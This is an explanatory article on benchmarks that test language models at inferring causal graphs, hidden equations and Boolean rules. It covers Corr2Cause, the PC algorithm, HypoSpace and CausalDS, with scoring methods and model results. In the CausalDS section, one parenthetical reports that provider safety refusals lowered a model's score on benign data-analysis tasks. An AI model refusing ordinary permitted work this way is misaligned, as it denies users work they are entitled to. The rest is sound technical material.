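# Benchmarks that test whether language models can infer causal graphs and hidden programs

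## Causal graphs, hypothesis spaces and grading by simulator

Causal discovery is the task of working out from data which parts of a system influence which others. Statisticians have written algorithms for it since around 1990, and researchers have built benchmarks that test large language models on it, mostly since 2025. In each benchmark, a program generates a small system, such as a handful of quantities that depend on one another through equations, and keeps the equations hidden. The model is given some data on the system's behaviour, and in many of the benchmarks it can also run experiments. It then submits a description of the hidden system, which another program checks against the truth. Some benchmarks use much the same set-up but hide a logical rule, a piece of code or an invented law of physics instead of a causal system.

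### Three variables and four graphs

Suppose a researcher records stress (A), hours of sleep lost (B) and headache severity (C) for several thousand people, and all three rise and fall together. One explanation is that stress makes people lose sleep and lost sleep gives them headaches, written A→B→C. This diagram is a causal graph. Each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point, so the graph is called a "directed acyclic graph", or DAG. Here A is a parent of B but only an ancestor of C, because stress affects headaches only through lost sleep.

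The graph leaves out how strong each influence is. A structural causal model (SCM) supplies that, with one equation per variable that computes it from its parents plus a noise term for everything the graph omits. If we measure each variable from its average, a simple SCM for the chain is

$$A = N_A, \qquad B = A + N_B, \qquad C = B + N_C,$$

where the three noise terms are independent of one another and follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance 1.

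Other causal graphs fit the same records. Bad sleep might cause both stress and headaches (A←B→C, a fork), or headaches might keep people awake and tiredness might make them stressed (A←B←C, the chain reversed). In both of these graphs, as in the original chain, stress and headaches correlate, but the correlation disappears among people who lost the same amount of sleep. Graphs that imply exactly the same independencies are "Markov equivalent", and in general no amount of passive observation can distinguish them.

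Three different causal graphs can give A, B and C the same joint distribution. In the SCM above, the variances of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, the covariance of A with B is 1, that of B with C is 2, and that of A with C is 1. A fork has the same variances and covariances if B has variance 2, A is B/2 plus noise of variance 1/2, and C is B plus noise of variance 1. So does the reversed chain if C has variance 3, B is 2C/3 plus noise of variance 2/3, and A is computed as in the fork. If the variables are Gaussian and have the same means in all three models, their joint distributions are identical, and even a million records would not show which model produced them.

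Breaking the tie between the chain and the fork requires further assumptions. *Causal Structure Learning*, a review by Squires and Uhler (2022), lists several that suffice, including linear equations with non-Gaussian noise, and Gaussian noise of equal variance throughout. In this example, someone who knew that all three noise terms had the same variance could pick out the chain, because the fork needs variances of 2, 1/2 and 1.

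In a fourth graph, A→B←C, stress (A) and headaches (C) separately cause sleep loss (B). Sleep loss is then a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Stress and headaches are unrelated in the whole population, but they become related among people with the same sleep loss, because if someone slept badly without being stressed, a headache is more likely to be the reason. The other three graphs show the reverse pattern, so observation can distinguish the collider from them. Squires and Uhler give the general rule that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them.

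The same small graphs show how correlations can mislead. In the fork, sleep is a confounder, a common cause that makes stress and headaches correlate although neither causes the other. If the researcher never recorded sleep, it would be a hidden confounder, and nothing in the data would explain the correlation. A selection effect arises when the chance of entering the data depends on the variables under study. In the collider graph, this happens if the researcher collects records only at a sleep clinic. Everyone there has lost a lot of sleep, so patients with little stress will tend to have worse headaches, a correlation that does not exist outside the clinic.

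Selection can also spoil experiments. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (Dai, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that records blood glucose and hearing ability, two unrelated quantities that each range evenly from 1 to 2. In the example, both contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and the trial enrols only people with the disease, meaning those whose two values add up to at least 3. An enrolled patient with a glucose value of 1.25 must therefore have a hearing value of at least 1.75. When the doctors lower glucose, hearing does not change but its relation to glucose does, and a standard discovery algorithm that does not account for the enrolment rule returns the false result that hearing affects blood glucose.

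### What an intervention adds

In an intervention, the experimenter changes a variable from outside the system and observes what else changes. Effects travel only forwards along the graph's arrows, so interventions can distinguish graphs that observation alone cannot.

| Graph | After a change to A | After a change to B |
|---|---|---|
| A→B→C (chain) | B and C respond | C responds |
| A←B→C (fork) | nothing else responds | A and C respond |
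| A←B←C (reversed chain) | nothing else responds | A responds |
| A→B←C (collider) | B responds | nothing else responds |

An experiment on stress distinguishes the chain from the fork and the reversed chain, but it cannot distinguish those two from each other. A single experiment on sleep distinguishes all three. The choice of experiment therefore matters, and most interactive benchmarks give the model a budget that limits how much it may observe or try before it answers.

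Interventions can be hard or soft. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its parents. In its strictest form, it sets the variable to a constant. For example, a sleep laboratory could fix everyone's bedtime and alarm, so that B equals some number b however stressed the person is. A shift intervention, which is one kind of soft intervention, adds to the variable and leaves its incoming arrows in place. If the laboratory instead wakes everyone one hour earlier than they would have woken, the equation becomes B = A + 1 + N_B. In the chain, either experiment shows that sleep affects headaches. The earlier alarm leaves the correlation between stress and headaches unchanged, whereas the fixed schedule removes it because sleep no longer depends on stress. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives knocking a gene out entirely as an example of a hard intervention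 and gene silencing as an example of a soft one.

A solver that mistakes one kind of intervention for the other will misread the results. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses shifts, which are soft interventions. When a model requests the value v for a variable, the simulator replaces the constant in that variable's equation with v and still adds the parents' contributions. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (ACDB; Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) uses hard interventions, which set the variable itself to v. Hard interventions are not always more informative than soft ones. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (2025) constructs cases with hidden causes in which soft interventions can distinguish two graphs but hard ones cannot.

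### Graphs, equations and programs as hypotheses

The hypothesis space is the set of all answers a solver could propose. There are 25 possible causal graphs on three named variables, 543 on four and 29,281 on five. The admissible set is the part of the space that fits everything seen so far. In the sleep example, good observational data cut the 25 graphs to three, and one experiment on sleep cuts the three to one. This holds if the true graph is the chain and every independence in the data reflects the graph rather than a coincidence of the numbers.

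The meaning of "fits" depends on the kind of data. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that counts admissible sets in full, includes a causal task in which the solver learns only which variables respond when an experimenter disturbs a given one. A graph fits if, for every disturbance, it predicts exactly the variables that responded. If disturbing A moves B and C, five graphs fit. If disturbing B then moves only C, two remain, the chain A→B→C and the same chain with an added arrow from A to C. Disturbing C moves nothing and rules out neither graph. Telling them apart requires holding B still while moving A, which single disturbances cannot do. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists this confusion of parents with ancestors among the main difficulties of its task.

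As with causal graphs, several programs can fit the same observations. In another HypoSpace task, the hidden rule is a short logical expression with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. Suppose the output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when both are 0. Then "x and y", "x or y", plain x and plain y all fit. If the output is also 0 when x = 1 and y = 0, that rules out "x or y" and plain x. If it is 0 again when x = 0 and y = 1, that rules out plain y, leaving "x and y" and any longer expression that computes the same thing.

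A hypothesis written as a program can be tested by running it. In *From Reasoning to Learning*, a survey of how language models form hypotheses, He and Chen (2025) define a hypothesis as something from which the observations logically follow, and they point out that this is hard to check in ordinary language. In their example, "Sam is a dragon" suggests danger to an English reader and good fortune to a Chinese one. But if code makes Sam a member of a dragon class that has a function for flying, it follows unambiguously that Sam can fly.

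When measurements are noisy, even the true equation misses most data points by a little, so an equation's fit is a matter of degree. The usual test is how well the equation predicts new cases. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), models submit an invented universe's law of motion as a Python function. The grading program runs the function and measures how far the predicted paths of new particles lie from the true ones. A wrong formula can do well on such a test, at least over the range tested, so predicting an outcome correctly is distinguished from mechanism recovery, which means stating the hidden graph or equations correctly.

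### From generator to grade

All these benchmarks follow roughly the same loop, starting with a program that generates systems at random. For ACDB, Deb and colleagues put the variables in a random order, draw a set number of arrows that all point forwards in that order (which rules out cycles), give each arrow a random strength, and shuffle the labels. Their program discards systems in which two paths nearly cancel out, since an influence that leaves almost no trace in the data would make the task unfair. A model that correctly answers that smoking causes lung cancer may only be repeating its training text, a problem Yang and colleagues discuss as the "causal parrot". The answer for a freshly sampled system isn't in any textbook, and designers can also remove the remaining hints. Liu and colleagues name variables with random strings. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) keep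 realistic names for the controls of, say, a greenhouse, but draw at random which control does what.

Next the model gets data, sometimes in one fixed batch. In the interactive benchmarks, the model can request more data by choosing experiments to run, and the simulator computes the results, even for experiments the designers didn't foresee.

The model must answer in a form that a program can read. In CausaLab, the answer is a list of parent–child pairs, an equation for one target variable and the numbers in that equation. In Causal Discovery Bench, it is a list of the direct causes of a single outcome, with the size of each effect. The grading program can then compare the answer with the hidden system item by item. When the answer is an action, the program simulates its effect. In ACED, the action is a repair to a failing production system, and the program computes how much of the possible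 improvement the repair achieves.

A grading program of this sort is a deterministic validator if it always gives the same answer the same grade, whether or not the data are noisy. HypoSpace's disturbances have no noise. ACDB's samples are noisy, but its scores follow exactly from the true graph, the submission and the budget. Wiemann and colleagues add 5% noise to the particle paths that the model sees and none to the paths used for grading. In the drone-design game from *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a program computes the score as the share of 1,000 simulated drones that survive a mission. Unless the random numbers are the same every time, this score varies between runs, and a design with a true survival rate of 70% will score a point or two above or below that.

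Even with exact grading, scores depend partly on luck in the data. At its hardest level, ACDB supplies only 15 rows of observations on seven variables, and even a perfect statistician would get some arrows wrong. A low score at that level therefore reflects both bad inference and bad luck, and running an ordinary statistical algorithm on the same data is a good way to estimate how much each contributes.

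The alternatives are human graders and language models acting as judges. Both can read free prose, which a validator can't, but they disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports 86% consistency when one model judges the same item repeatedly, which is comparable to human agreement in some earlier studies, but only 76% agreement between different judge models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran one judge ten times on the same answers. The scores varied only slightly, but by about as much as the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. A judge can also be consistently wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures agreement with human ratings separately from self-consistency.

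Some benchmarks in this area also use judges for grading. DiscoverPhysics and CausalGame require a written explanation and score it against a rubric; in DiscoverPhysics, a language model does the scoring. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), a language model decides whether a proposed equation is algebraically equivalent to the true one. These scores deserve less trust than the computed scores reported with them, but a rubric may be the only practical way to test whether a model can explain what it found.

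### Scoring a graph

Two scores for graphs, edge F1 and structural Hamming distance (SHD), recur throughout. Suppose the true arrows are A→B and B→C, and a model answers A→B and C→B. One of its two arrows is right, so precision is 1/2. It found one of the two true arrows, so recall is 1/2. Edge F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.5. SHD counts missing, extra and reversed arrows, and here it is 1 because C→B is reversed. F1 penalizes a reversed arrow more heavily because it counts as both a false arrow, which lowers precision, and a missing one, which lowers recall.

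The table adds three other answers to the same problem.

| Answer (truth: A→B, B→C) | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD | Can it fit the observational data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B, C→B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | no |
| B→A, B→C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| B→A, C→B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| A→B, B→C, A→C | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | yes, if A→C has zero strength |

The collider in the top row and the fork below it get the same F1 score, although observational data can rule out the collider and only an experiment can rule out the fork. The reversed chain scores 0 even though it fits every observation. A model that cannot intervene could reason flawlessly and still score 1, 0.5 or 0, because it has to pick at random among the three equivalent graphs. Deb and colleagues therefore also score each answer only on what observation can establish, which for this chain is that A is linked to B and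 B to C.

Estimating the equations of the graph with the extra arrow from plenty of data would give A→C a strength of about zero, so the graph would still predict the result of every intervention correctly. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) makes the general point that a graph can have a non-zero SHD and still give the right causal effects. The fork also has an SHD of 1, but it gives the wrong effect of stress on headaches.

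## Corr2Cause: inferring causes from stated correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark that gives the model a summary of the data instead of the data itself. Each item describes, in plain English, a closed system of two to six variables, meaning one with no hidden causes. It lists which pairs correlate and which are independent, either outright or given other variables. It ends with a claim that one variable causes another, directly or indirectly, or that two variables have a common cause or a common effect. The model has to judge whether the claim follows.

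To compute the correct answers, Jin and colleagues used a program to list the possible graphs, then grouped those that imply the same independencies (Markov equivalent graphs). A claim is labeled "yes" only if it holds in every graph of the group that matches the text. Suppose A, B and C all correlate with one another, and A and C are independent given B. As in the sleep example, three graphs fit: the chain A→B→C, the fork A←B→C and the reversed chain A←B←C. "A directly causes B" is true only in the first, so the label is "no", even if the item was generated from that chain. If A and C each correlate with B but are independent of each other, only the collider A→B←C fits, so the same claim is labeled "yes".

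Most of the correct answers are therefore no. The answer is yes for only 3% of the three-variable items and 19% of the six-variable ones. The dataset has 207,972 items, including 1,162 in the test set.

Corr2Cause tests deduction, because its labels follow from the text alone. Unlike in benchmarks that supply a small sample of data, an unrepresentative sample cannot lower a model's score.

### Solving an item with the PC algorithm

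The standard way to solve such an item is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) includes a test item that requires every step of the algorithm. The item has five variables and four independencies. A and B are independent without conditioning on other variables. B and D are independent only given A and C, as are D and E. C and E are independent only given A and B. The claim is that A and C have a common effect.

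1. **Remove lines.** Draw a line between every pair of variables, ten in all, and delete the line between any two that are independent, outright or given others. This removes A–B, B–D, D–E and C–E. Six lines remain: A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D.
2. **Find the colliders.** Look for two variables that have no line between them but share a neighbour. If the neighbour is not among the variables that made them independent, both arrows point into it. A and B share the neighbours C and E, and they are independent without any help, so A→C←B and A→E←B. B and D share the neighbour C, but they are independent only given A and C, so C is not a collider between those two.
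3. **Propagate.** Direct any remaining line if one of its two directions would create a new collider or a loop. D→C would make C a collider between B and D, so the arrow is C→D. D→A would close the loop A→C→D→A, so the arrow is A→D.
4. **Check the claim.** Every line now has a direction, so only one graph fits. D receives arrows from both A and C, and the answer is yes.

In many items, some lines stay undirected after the third step. The claim then has to hold for every way of directing them that adds no collider or loop.

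With real data, the independencies in the first step come from statistical tests, which can be wrong. Corr2Cause provides the independencies directly, so a short program that follows these steps can answer every item. The task is harder for language models. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, had instructions for the algorithm and wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning about this item, but wrongly deleted the line between A and D and answered no.

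### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models in 2023, prompting the generative ones to answer only yes or no. Their main measure is F1 on the "yes" label, which works like edge F1 but counts claims instead of arrows. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100. The best model, BART MNLI, scored 33.4. It is much smaller than GPT-4 and was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues compare these scores with 20.4 for random guessing, but the fairer baseline is the 26.4 that GPT-3 Curie got by answering yes to everything, which GPT-4 beat by only 2.7 points.

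They then trained models on the benchmark's training items. The best, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, scored 94.7, but fell to 55.5 when they reworded the claims and to 67.9 when they reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. A similarly trained GPT-3 model fell from 85.5 to 47.0 on the renamed items. Some wording hints at the answer (the phrase "a cause for" appears mostly in claims that don't follow), and the trained models had evidently learned such cues.

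Later work changed the prompts. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) led five models through the PC algorithm one question at a time. All five improved, and the results held up when the variables were renamed and the text was reworded. *Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025) had a model write down a graph of the stated correlations before answering. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) gave each of the four PC steps its own prompt and used a small program to pass the results from each step to the next. In a 2026 method by Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, the model first fills in a fixed form with the lines, colliders and arrows, then checks the claim against it in a second turn.

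| Date of study | Model | F1 from one prompt | F1 with a written graph or separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 29.1 (no PC instructions) | – |
| May 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 32.7 (no PC instructions) | 48.3 |
| July 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| July 2025 | o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| September 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| September 2026 | Gemma-4-31B | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini | 85.4 | 88.6 |

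The rise from 29 to 89 has at least two causes, and the table can't fully separate them. The models improved, and the prompts from July 2025 on also explained the PC algorithm. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, scored hardly better than GPT-4 when its prompt didn't explain the algorithm and it had to answer yes or no.

Renaming now has little effect on scores. In single runs with PC instructions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 73.0 on the original items, 72.3 on the renamed ones and 75.4 on the reworded ones. So it seems that the near-chance results of 2023 were due to those models and that prompt, and that scores collapsed after renaming because models had been trained on the benchmark's own phrasing. The 2026 scores come from small and mid-sized models, and the largest current ones may well do better.

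The remaining errors seem to come from failing to keep track of intermediate results. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar scored each step separately and found that o3-mini got an F1 of 1.00 (on a scale of 0 to 1) for the lines and 0.99 for the colliders, but 0.95 after propagation and 0.84 on the final claims. One wrong arrow early on can spoil the last step, so these scores don't show that checking the claim is the hard part. In 2026, Sun and colleagues replaced Qwen's graphs with correct ones, and most of the remaining errors disappeared, mainly in cases where the model had failed to produce a usable graph. The fixed form also matters. When the model still had two turns but wrote its first analysis in ordinary prose, the score fell to 67.6, below that of the single prompt.

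### Extended Corr2Cause and its interventional loop

In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) attribute the difficulty to something more basic than bookkeeping and argue that no amount of ordinary training or prompting with examples can fix it.

Their theorem concerns predictors that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. If the features of two answers have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, the scores differ by at most

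$$B\kappa\sqrt{2\delta},$$

where B limits the size of the weights and κ the size of the features. With d variables, the text grows roughly as d², while a right and a wrong chain of reasoning may differ only in their last few words. So δ shrinks like 1/d², and the largest possible gap between the scores shrinks like 1/d.

The bound is simple and mathematically correct, but applying it to language models requires several further assumptions. Training yields a predictor of this kind only if it leaves the model's internal features almost unchanged. Even a small gap can favour the right answer. The argument also doesn't really depend on causation. It would apply equally to any long question whose right and wrong answers differ by a few words at the end, and models answer many such questions reliably.

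Roy and Parbhoo's remedy is Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization (A-CBO), which moves the choice of graph to an outside program. The model reads the item and proposes eight candidate graphs, which start with equal weight. The program then finds the question of the form "does C change if we set A?" whose answer would best separate the candidates. The model answers yes or no three times, and the program uses the majority answer. It multiplies the weight of each graph that predicted this answer by 0.9 and the weights of the others by 0.1, rescales the weights, and picks the next question. It stops when one graph dominates, or after 20 rounds. The verdict on the claim comes from that graph.

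Roy and Parbhoo report that the loop raised GLM-5.1's F1 on Corr2Cause from 34.2 to 93.2 and LLaMA-7B's from 26.8 to 72.6. They also built Extended Corr2Cause, with graphs of 7 to 24 variables and 1,000 test items for each size. GLM-5.1's accuracy on it rose from 62.4% to 83.2%. After training on 1.3 million of the new items, RoBERTa-Large averaged 52.2% accuracy and fell to 35.1% on the largest graphs.

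However, the "interventions" are questions that the same model answers from the same text, not experiments with a simulator or new data. If the candidates are the chain A→B→C and the fork A←B→C, the text fits both equally well, so the model can only guess whether setting A changes C. If it guesses yes, the chain's weight rises from 50% to 90%, and two more answers in the chain's favour raise it to 99.9%. The program treats the three answers as independent evidence, although the model may be repeating the same guess.

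Settling on a single graph is also the wrong aim for this benchmark. If the loop picks the chain, it will accept "A directly causes B", but the correct label is no because the fork fits too. Roy and Parbhoo write that the chain and the fork require opposite labels, but the benchmark's rule allows only one label for each pair of text and claim. The loop may still help when only one graph fits, by splitting a long deduction into short questions.

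The comparison with unaided models isn't fair either. Those models got a direct question without PC instructions, while in the loop, after the model had proposed the graphs, it could be asked up to 60 questions. A better control would give the unaided model the same number of calls, or have a program check the eight candidates against the stated independencies without further answers from the model. The scores are also hard to compare with those in the table above, because Roy and Parbhoo average F1 over the kinds of claim and describe a test set of 7,524 items. The original test set has 1,162 items, and 7,524 is the number of five-variable *training* items in the original dataset.

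The extended set's labels raise a more serious problem. In the main text, Roy and Parbhoo describe all of its test items as negative, in which case a program that always answers no would score 100%. But their table of statistics lists 16% to 46% of items as positive, depending on graph size. If the test items follow those shares, always answering no would score about 63% on average, as much as unaided GLM-5.1 and more than the trained RoBERTa. RoBERTa's 35% on the largest graphs also fits the theorem poorly. A model that cannot tell two answers apart should score about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa would have scored 65% with every answer reversed. Roy and Parbhoo suggest that it had learned surface cues that predict the wrong answer on larger graphs.

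Their results are compatible with the simpler explanation from the prompting studies, that models lose track of long deductions and do better when something else keeps track of the steps, so they are weak evidence for a barrier that only interventions can remove.

### The causal-parrot argument

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gave a different reason to doubt that language models reason about causes. A scientist can infer from measurements on many mountains that altitude affects temperature, while a language model can pick up this fact from an encyclopedia. Both will answer a question about the effect correctly, but only the scientist has inferred it.

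This also explains how a model trained by passive observation could answer causal questions. Its training text contains people's reports of causal facts, and the model can learn which reports go with which questions. Zečević and colleagues formalise this as a "meta" SCM, a causal model whose variables are facts about another causal model. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the relevant fact was in its training data.

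They didn't test the conjecture directly, since that would require tracing each answer to its source. Instead, they asked 20 questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, with chains of up to ten variables. GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got all of them right, although an earlier version of the questions was online before GPT-4's training ended. In a second test, some of the chains linked invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-4 answered all six of those correctly, but only four of the five about melting ice caps and rising seas.

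The usual reply is to test models on generated systems with arbitrary names, with no published facts to recall. Corr2Cause is such a test, so its 2025 and 2026 scores are evidence against the conjecture in its literal form. Jin and colleagues did put the items online, including the renamed versions, so newer models may have seen them in training. But memorised answers can't fully explain the results. When Sun and colleagues hid an item's text and gave Qwen a different valid graph that reversed the correct answer, the model switched to the new answer in 90% of cases.

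A defender of the argument could say that the models now recite a *method*. Zečević and colleagues already make the point that a model given worked examples in a prompt may just copy the pattern of reasoning, as a child may carry out a sum without understanding it. That may be true, but it is a much weaker criticism, because the PC algorithm also just follows a fixed procedure, and it gives correct answers for graphs that nobody has drawn before.

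### CausalDS: stories, data and code

Corr2Cause has a fixed public test set, so some doubt about memorisation will always remain, and it gives the model the statistical results. CLadder, another 2023 benchmark by Jin and different colleagues, computes its answers from small causal models but supplies the necessary probabilities in the question. *CausalDS*, first posted by Leban, Saarinen and Sun in July 2026, samples a new SCM for each problem and uses a language model to write a story around it. The model under test gets a table of data and a sandbox in which to run code, and a deterministic validator grades its answers.

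In one problem, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. Because of this hidden confounder, the graph and the data do not determine the average effect of irrigation on erosion, however many rows the table has. The correct response in such cases is to abstain. In other problems the answer exists but is hard to calculate, because the table replaces important variables with noisy measurements and gives their true values for only a few rows.

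The story describes the graph, so CausalDS doesn't test whether a model can discover one from data. All twelve models that Leban and colleagues tested read the graph off the story almost perfectly, but working out what can be inferred from the graph was harder. On an exam of 100 tasks modelled on real datasets, GPT-6 Astra got 96% of the discrete answers right, abstentions included, and the other eleven models got between 59% and 81%. (Safety refusals by the provider lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score of 69%.) The most common reasoning error was to declare an effect computable when it wasn't, usually because the problem contained a variable like the subsidy, which influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. Such a variable, called an "instrument", does allow an estimate under extra assumptions that the graph alone doesn't supply, such as an effect of the same size on every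 farm.

On a harder exam of 200 tasks with noisier measurements, GPT-6 Astra again had the highest share of correct discrete answers, at 90%, but ranked fourth overall, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its weakness was estimating its own uncertainty, and the other models shared this weakness to some degree. On both exams, the models' 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In about three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred in the right place but too narrow.

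## HypoSpace: finding every explanation that fits the data

HypoSpace, which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives a model a few observations that several hypotheses explain equally well. The model has to find those hypotheses itself, whereas in Corr2Cause it only judges one claim about the graphs that fit a text, and a program finds those graphs to label the item. In HypoSpace, the model proposes one hypothesis at a time, usually until it has had as many tries as there are correct answers. It cannot ask for more data, unlike in Auto-Discovery-Bench, an earlier benchmark from the same group in which the model chooses experiments.

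The motivating example in HypoSpace is the EEG, a recording of voltages on the scalp. Infinitely many patterns of activity inside the brain would produce the same recording, so a researcher who stops at the first pattern that fits may well have the wrong one. A test that only checks whether an answer fits the data would still give that researcher full marks.

### Validity, Uniqueness and Recovery

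Suppose M hypotheses fit the observations and the model makes N proposals. Let $v_i$ be 1 if proposal i fits the observations and 0 if it doesn't, and let $u_i$ be 1 if proposal i differs from all earlier ones and 0 if it repeats one. The three scores are

$$\text{Validity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i, \qquad \text{Uniqueness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i, \qquad \text{Recovery} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i u_i .$$

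In the earlier example, disturbing A changes both B and C, and five graphs fit. A model might propose the fork B←A→C, then the chain A→B→C, then the same chain again, then B→A→C, and finally A→C→B. The fourth proposal is wrong because A has no effect on B in that graph. Four of the five proposals fit, so Validity is 80%. Four were new when the model made them, so Uniqueness is also 80%. Only three both fit and were new, so Recovery is 60%.

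Uniqueness on its own means little, since a model can score 100% with a stream of different wrong answers. Recovery is the main score.

In most of their tests, Chen and colleagues set N equal to M. A perfect solver then scores 100% on all three measures, but needs every try to do so. Recovery also cannot exceed Validity, and the gap between them is the share of tries that repeated an earlier correct answer.

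### Graphs, stacks and Boolean expressions

The benchmark has three kinds of problem, each small enough for a program to list all the correct answers.

In the causal problems, as in that example, the model learns only which variables respond to each disturbance. *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models for such tasks, includes a problem with four variables. Disturbing B changes nothing, disturbing C changes B and D, and disturbing D changes B. The graph must contain D→B, because D affects B and has no other route to it. It must contain C→D for the same reason. An arrow from C to B is optional, since C already reaches B through D. No disturbance changed A, so no arrow points into it. The problem doesn't show what happens when A is disturbed, so A may point to any combination of the other three variables, including none. With two options for C→B and eight for A's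 arrows, 2 × 8 = 16 graphs fit the data.

The validator counts two graphs as the same only if they have the same arrows between the same named variables.

In the spatial problems, the model sees a grid from above and has to propose a three-dimensional arrangement of blocks that matches the view. Blocks can't float, so each occupied cell is the top of a solid column and the only unknown is its height. With heights from one to three, a view with three occupied cells allows 3³ = 27 arrangements. The paper describes the difficulty levels as one, two or three "views", but in Chen and colleagues' code they are the number of occupied cells in a single view. A larger test has 125 arrangements, which is what three columns of up to five blocks would give.

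The third kind of problem hides a logical (Boolean) expression in x and y and is a simplified model of gene interaction. x and y stand for a trait in the mother and the father, and the output stands for that trait in the offspring. The language model sees the output for some of the four possible input combinations and proposes an expression that matches those outputs. The benchmark limits which operators an expression may use and how deeply it may nest them.

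The number of answers depends on which expressions the grading program treats as the same. The program ignores order ("x and y" is the same as "y and x"), repetition ("x and x" is the same as "x") and the grouping of identical operators. It doesn't treat expressions as the same just because they always give the same output.

The effect is large even in the small version of the task that Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe, which allows AND, OR and NOT nested at most two deep. Without constants, those rules give 34 distinct expressions, but between them they have only 14 truth tables (a truth table lists the output for each of the four inputs). Suppose the model knows only that the output is 1 when both inputs are 1. Twenty expressions fit:

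| Behaviour | Expressions counted as separate hypotheses |
|---|---|
| always 1 | x or not x; y or not y; (not x) or (x or y); (not y) or (x or y) |
| same as x | x; not not x; x and (x or y); x or (x and y) |
| same as y | y; not not y; y and (x or y); y or (x and y) |
| x and y | x and y; (x and y) and (x or y) |
| x or y | x or y; (x and y) or (x or y) |
| x or not y | x or not y; (not y) or (x and y) |
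| y or not x | y or not x; (not x) or (x and y) |

A solver that listed each possible behaviour once, and then stopped, would have a Recovery of 7 out of 20, or 35%.

No observation of x, y and the output can distinguish "x" from "x or (x and y)", so it's hard to see what a researcher would gain from having both. Chen and colleagues regard the expressions in a row as different mechanisms. This has some merit, because two circuits with the same overall behaviour can respond differently when one component breaks, but nobody can break a component in this task. Experiments could distinguish the causal graphs, however. In the four-variable problem, for instance, changing C while holding D fixed would show whether the optional arrow from C to B exists. Low Recovery therefore matters more in the causal problems than in the Boolean ones.

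### Scores of seven models

Chen and colleagues tested seven models released between May 2024 (GPT-4o) and August 2025 (GPT-5). The table gives Recovery in percent.

| Model | Graphs, 4 variables | Graphs, 6 variables | 27 block arrangements | Boolean, easy | Boolean, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 100 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.2 | 95.1 | 100 | 47.4 |
| Grok-4 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 89.3 | 36.5 |
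| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.2 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 77.5 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 69.9 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 38.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.0 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 |

Three models found nearly every graph and every arrangement of blocks. Chen and colleagues class the first five models as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the other two as ordinary models. Claude Opus 4 looks out of place among the first five because it used about 390,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, not much more than GPT-4o's 320,000, while the other four used between 1.3 and 2.5 million. It probably ran with little or no extended reasoning, which would explain its scores better than a weakness particular to that model.

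Because three models were already close to the maximum scores, Chen and colleagues gave them larger problems. With 160 graphs to find, all three had a Validity of 100%, but Recovery fell to 72.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 71.2% for GPT-5 and 57.7% for Grok-4. With 125 arrangements of blocks to find, Grok-4 found 79.2%, GPT-5 75.2% and Gemini 64.8%, again with no invalid proposals. Those percentages are exactly 99, 94 and 81 out of 125, so each may come from a single run on one problem.

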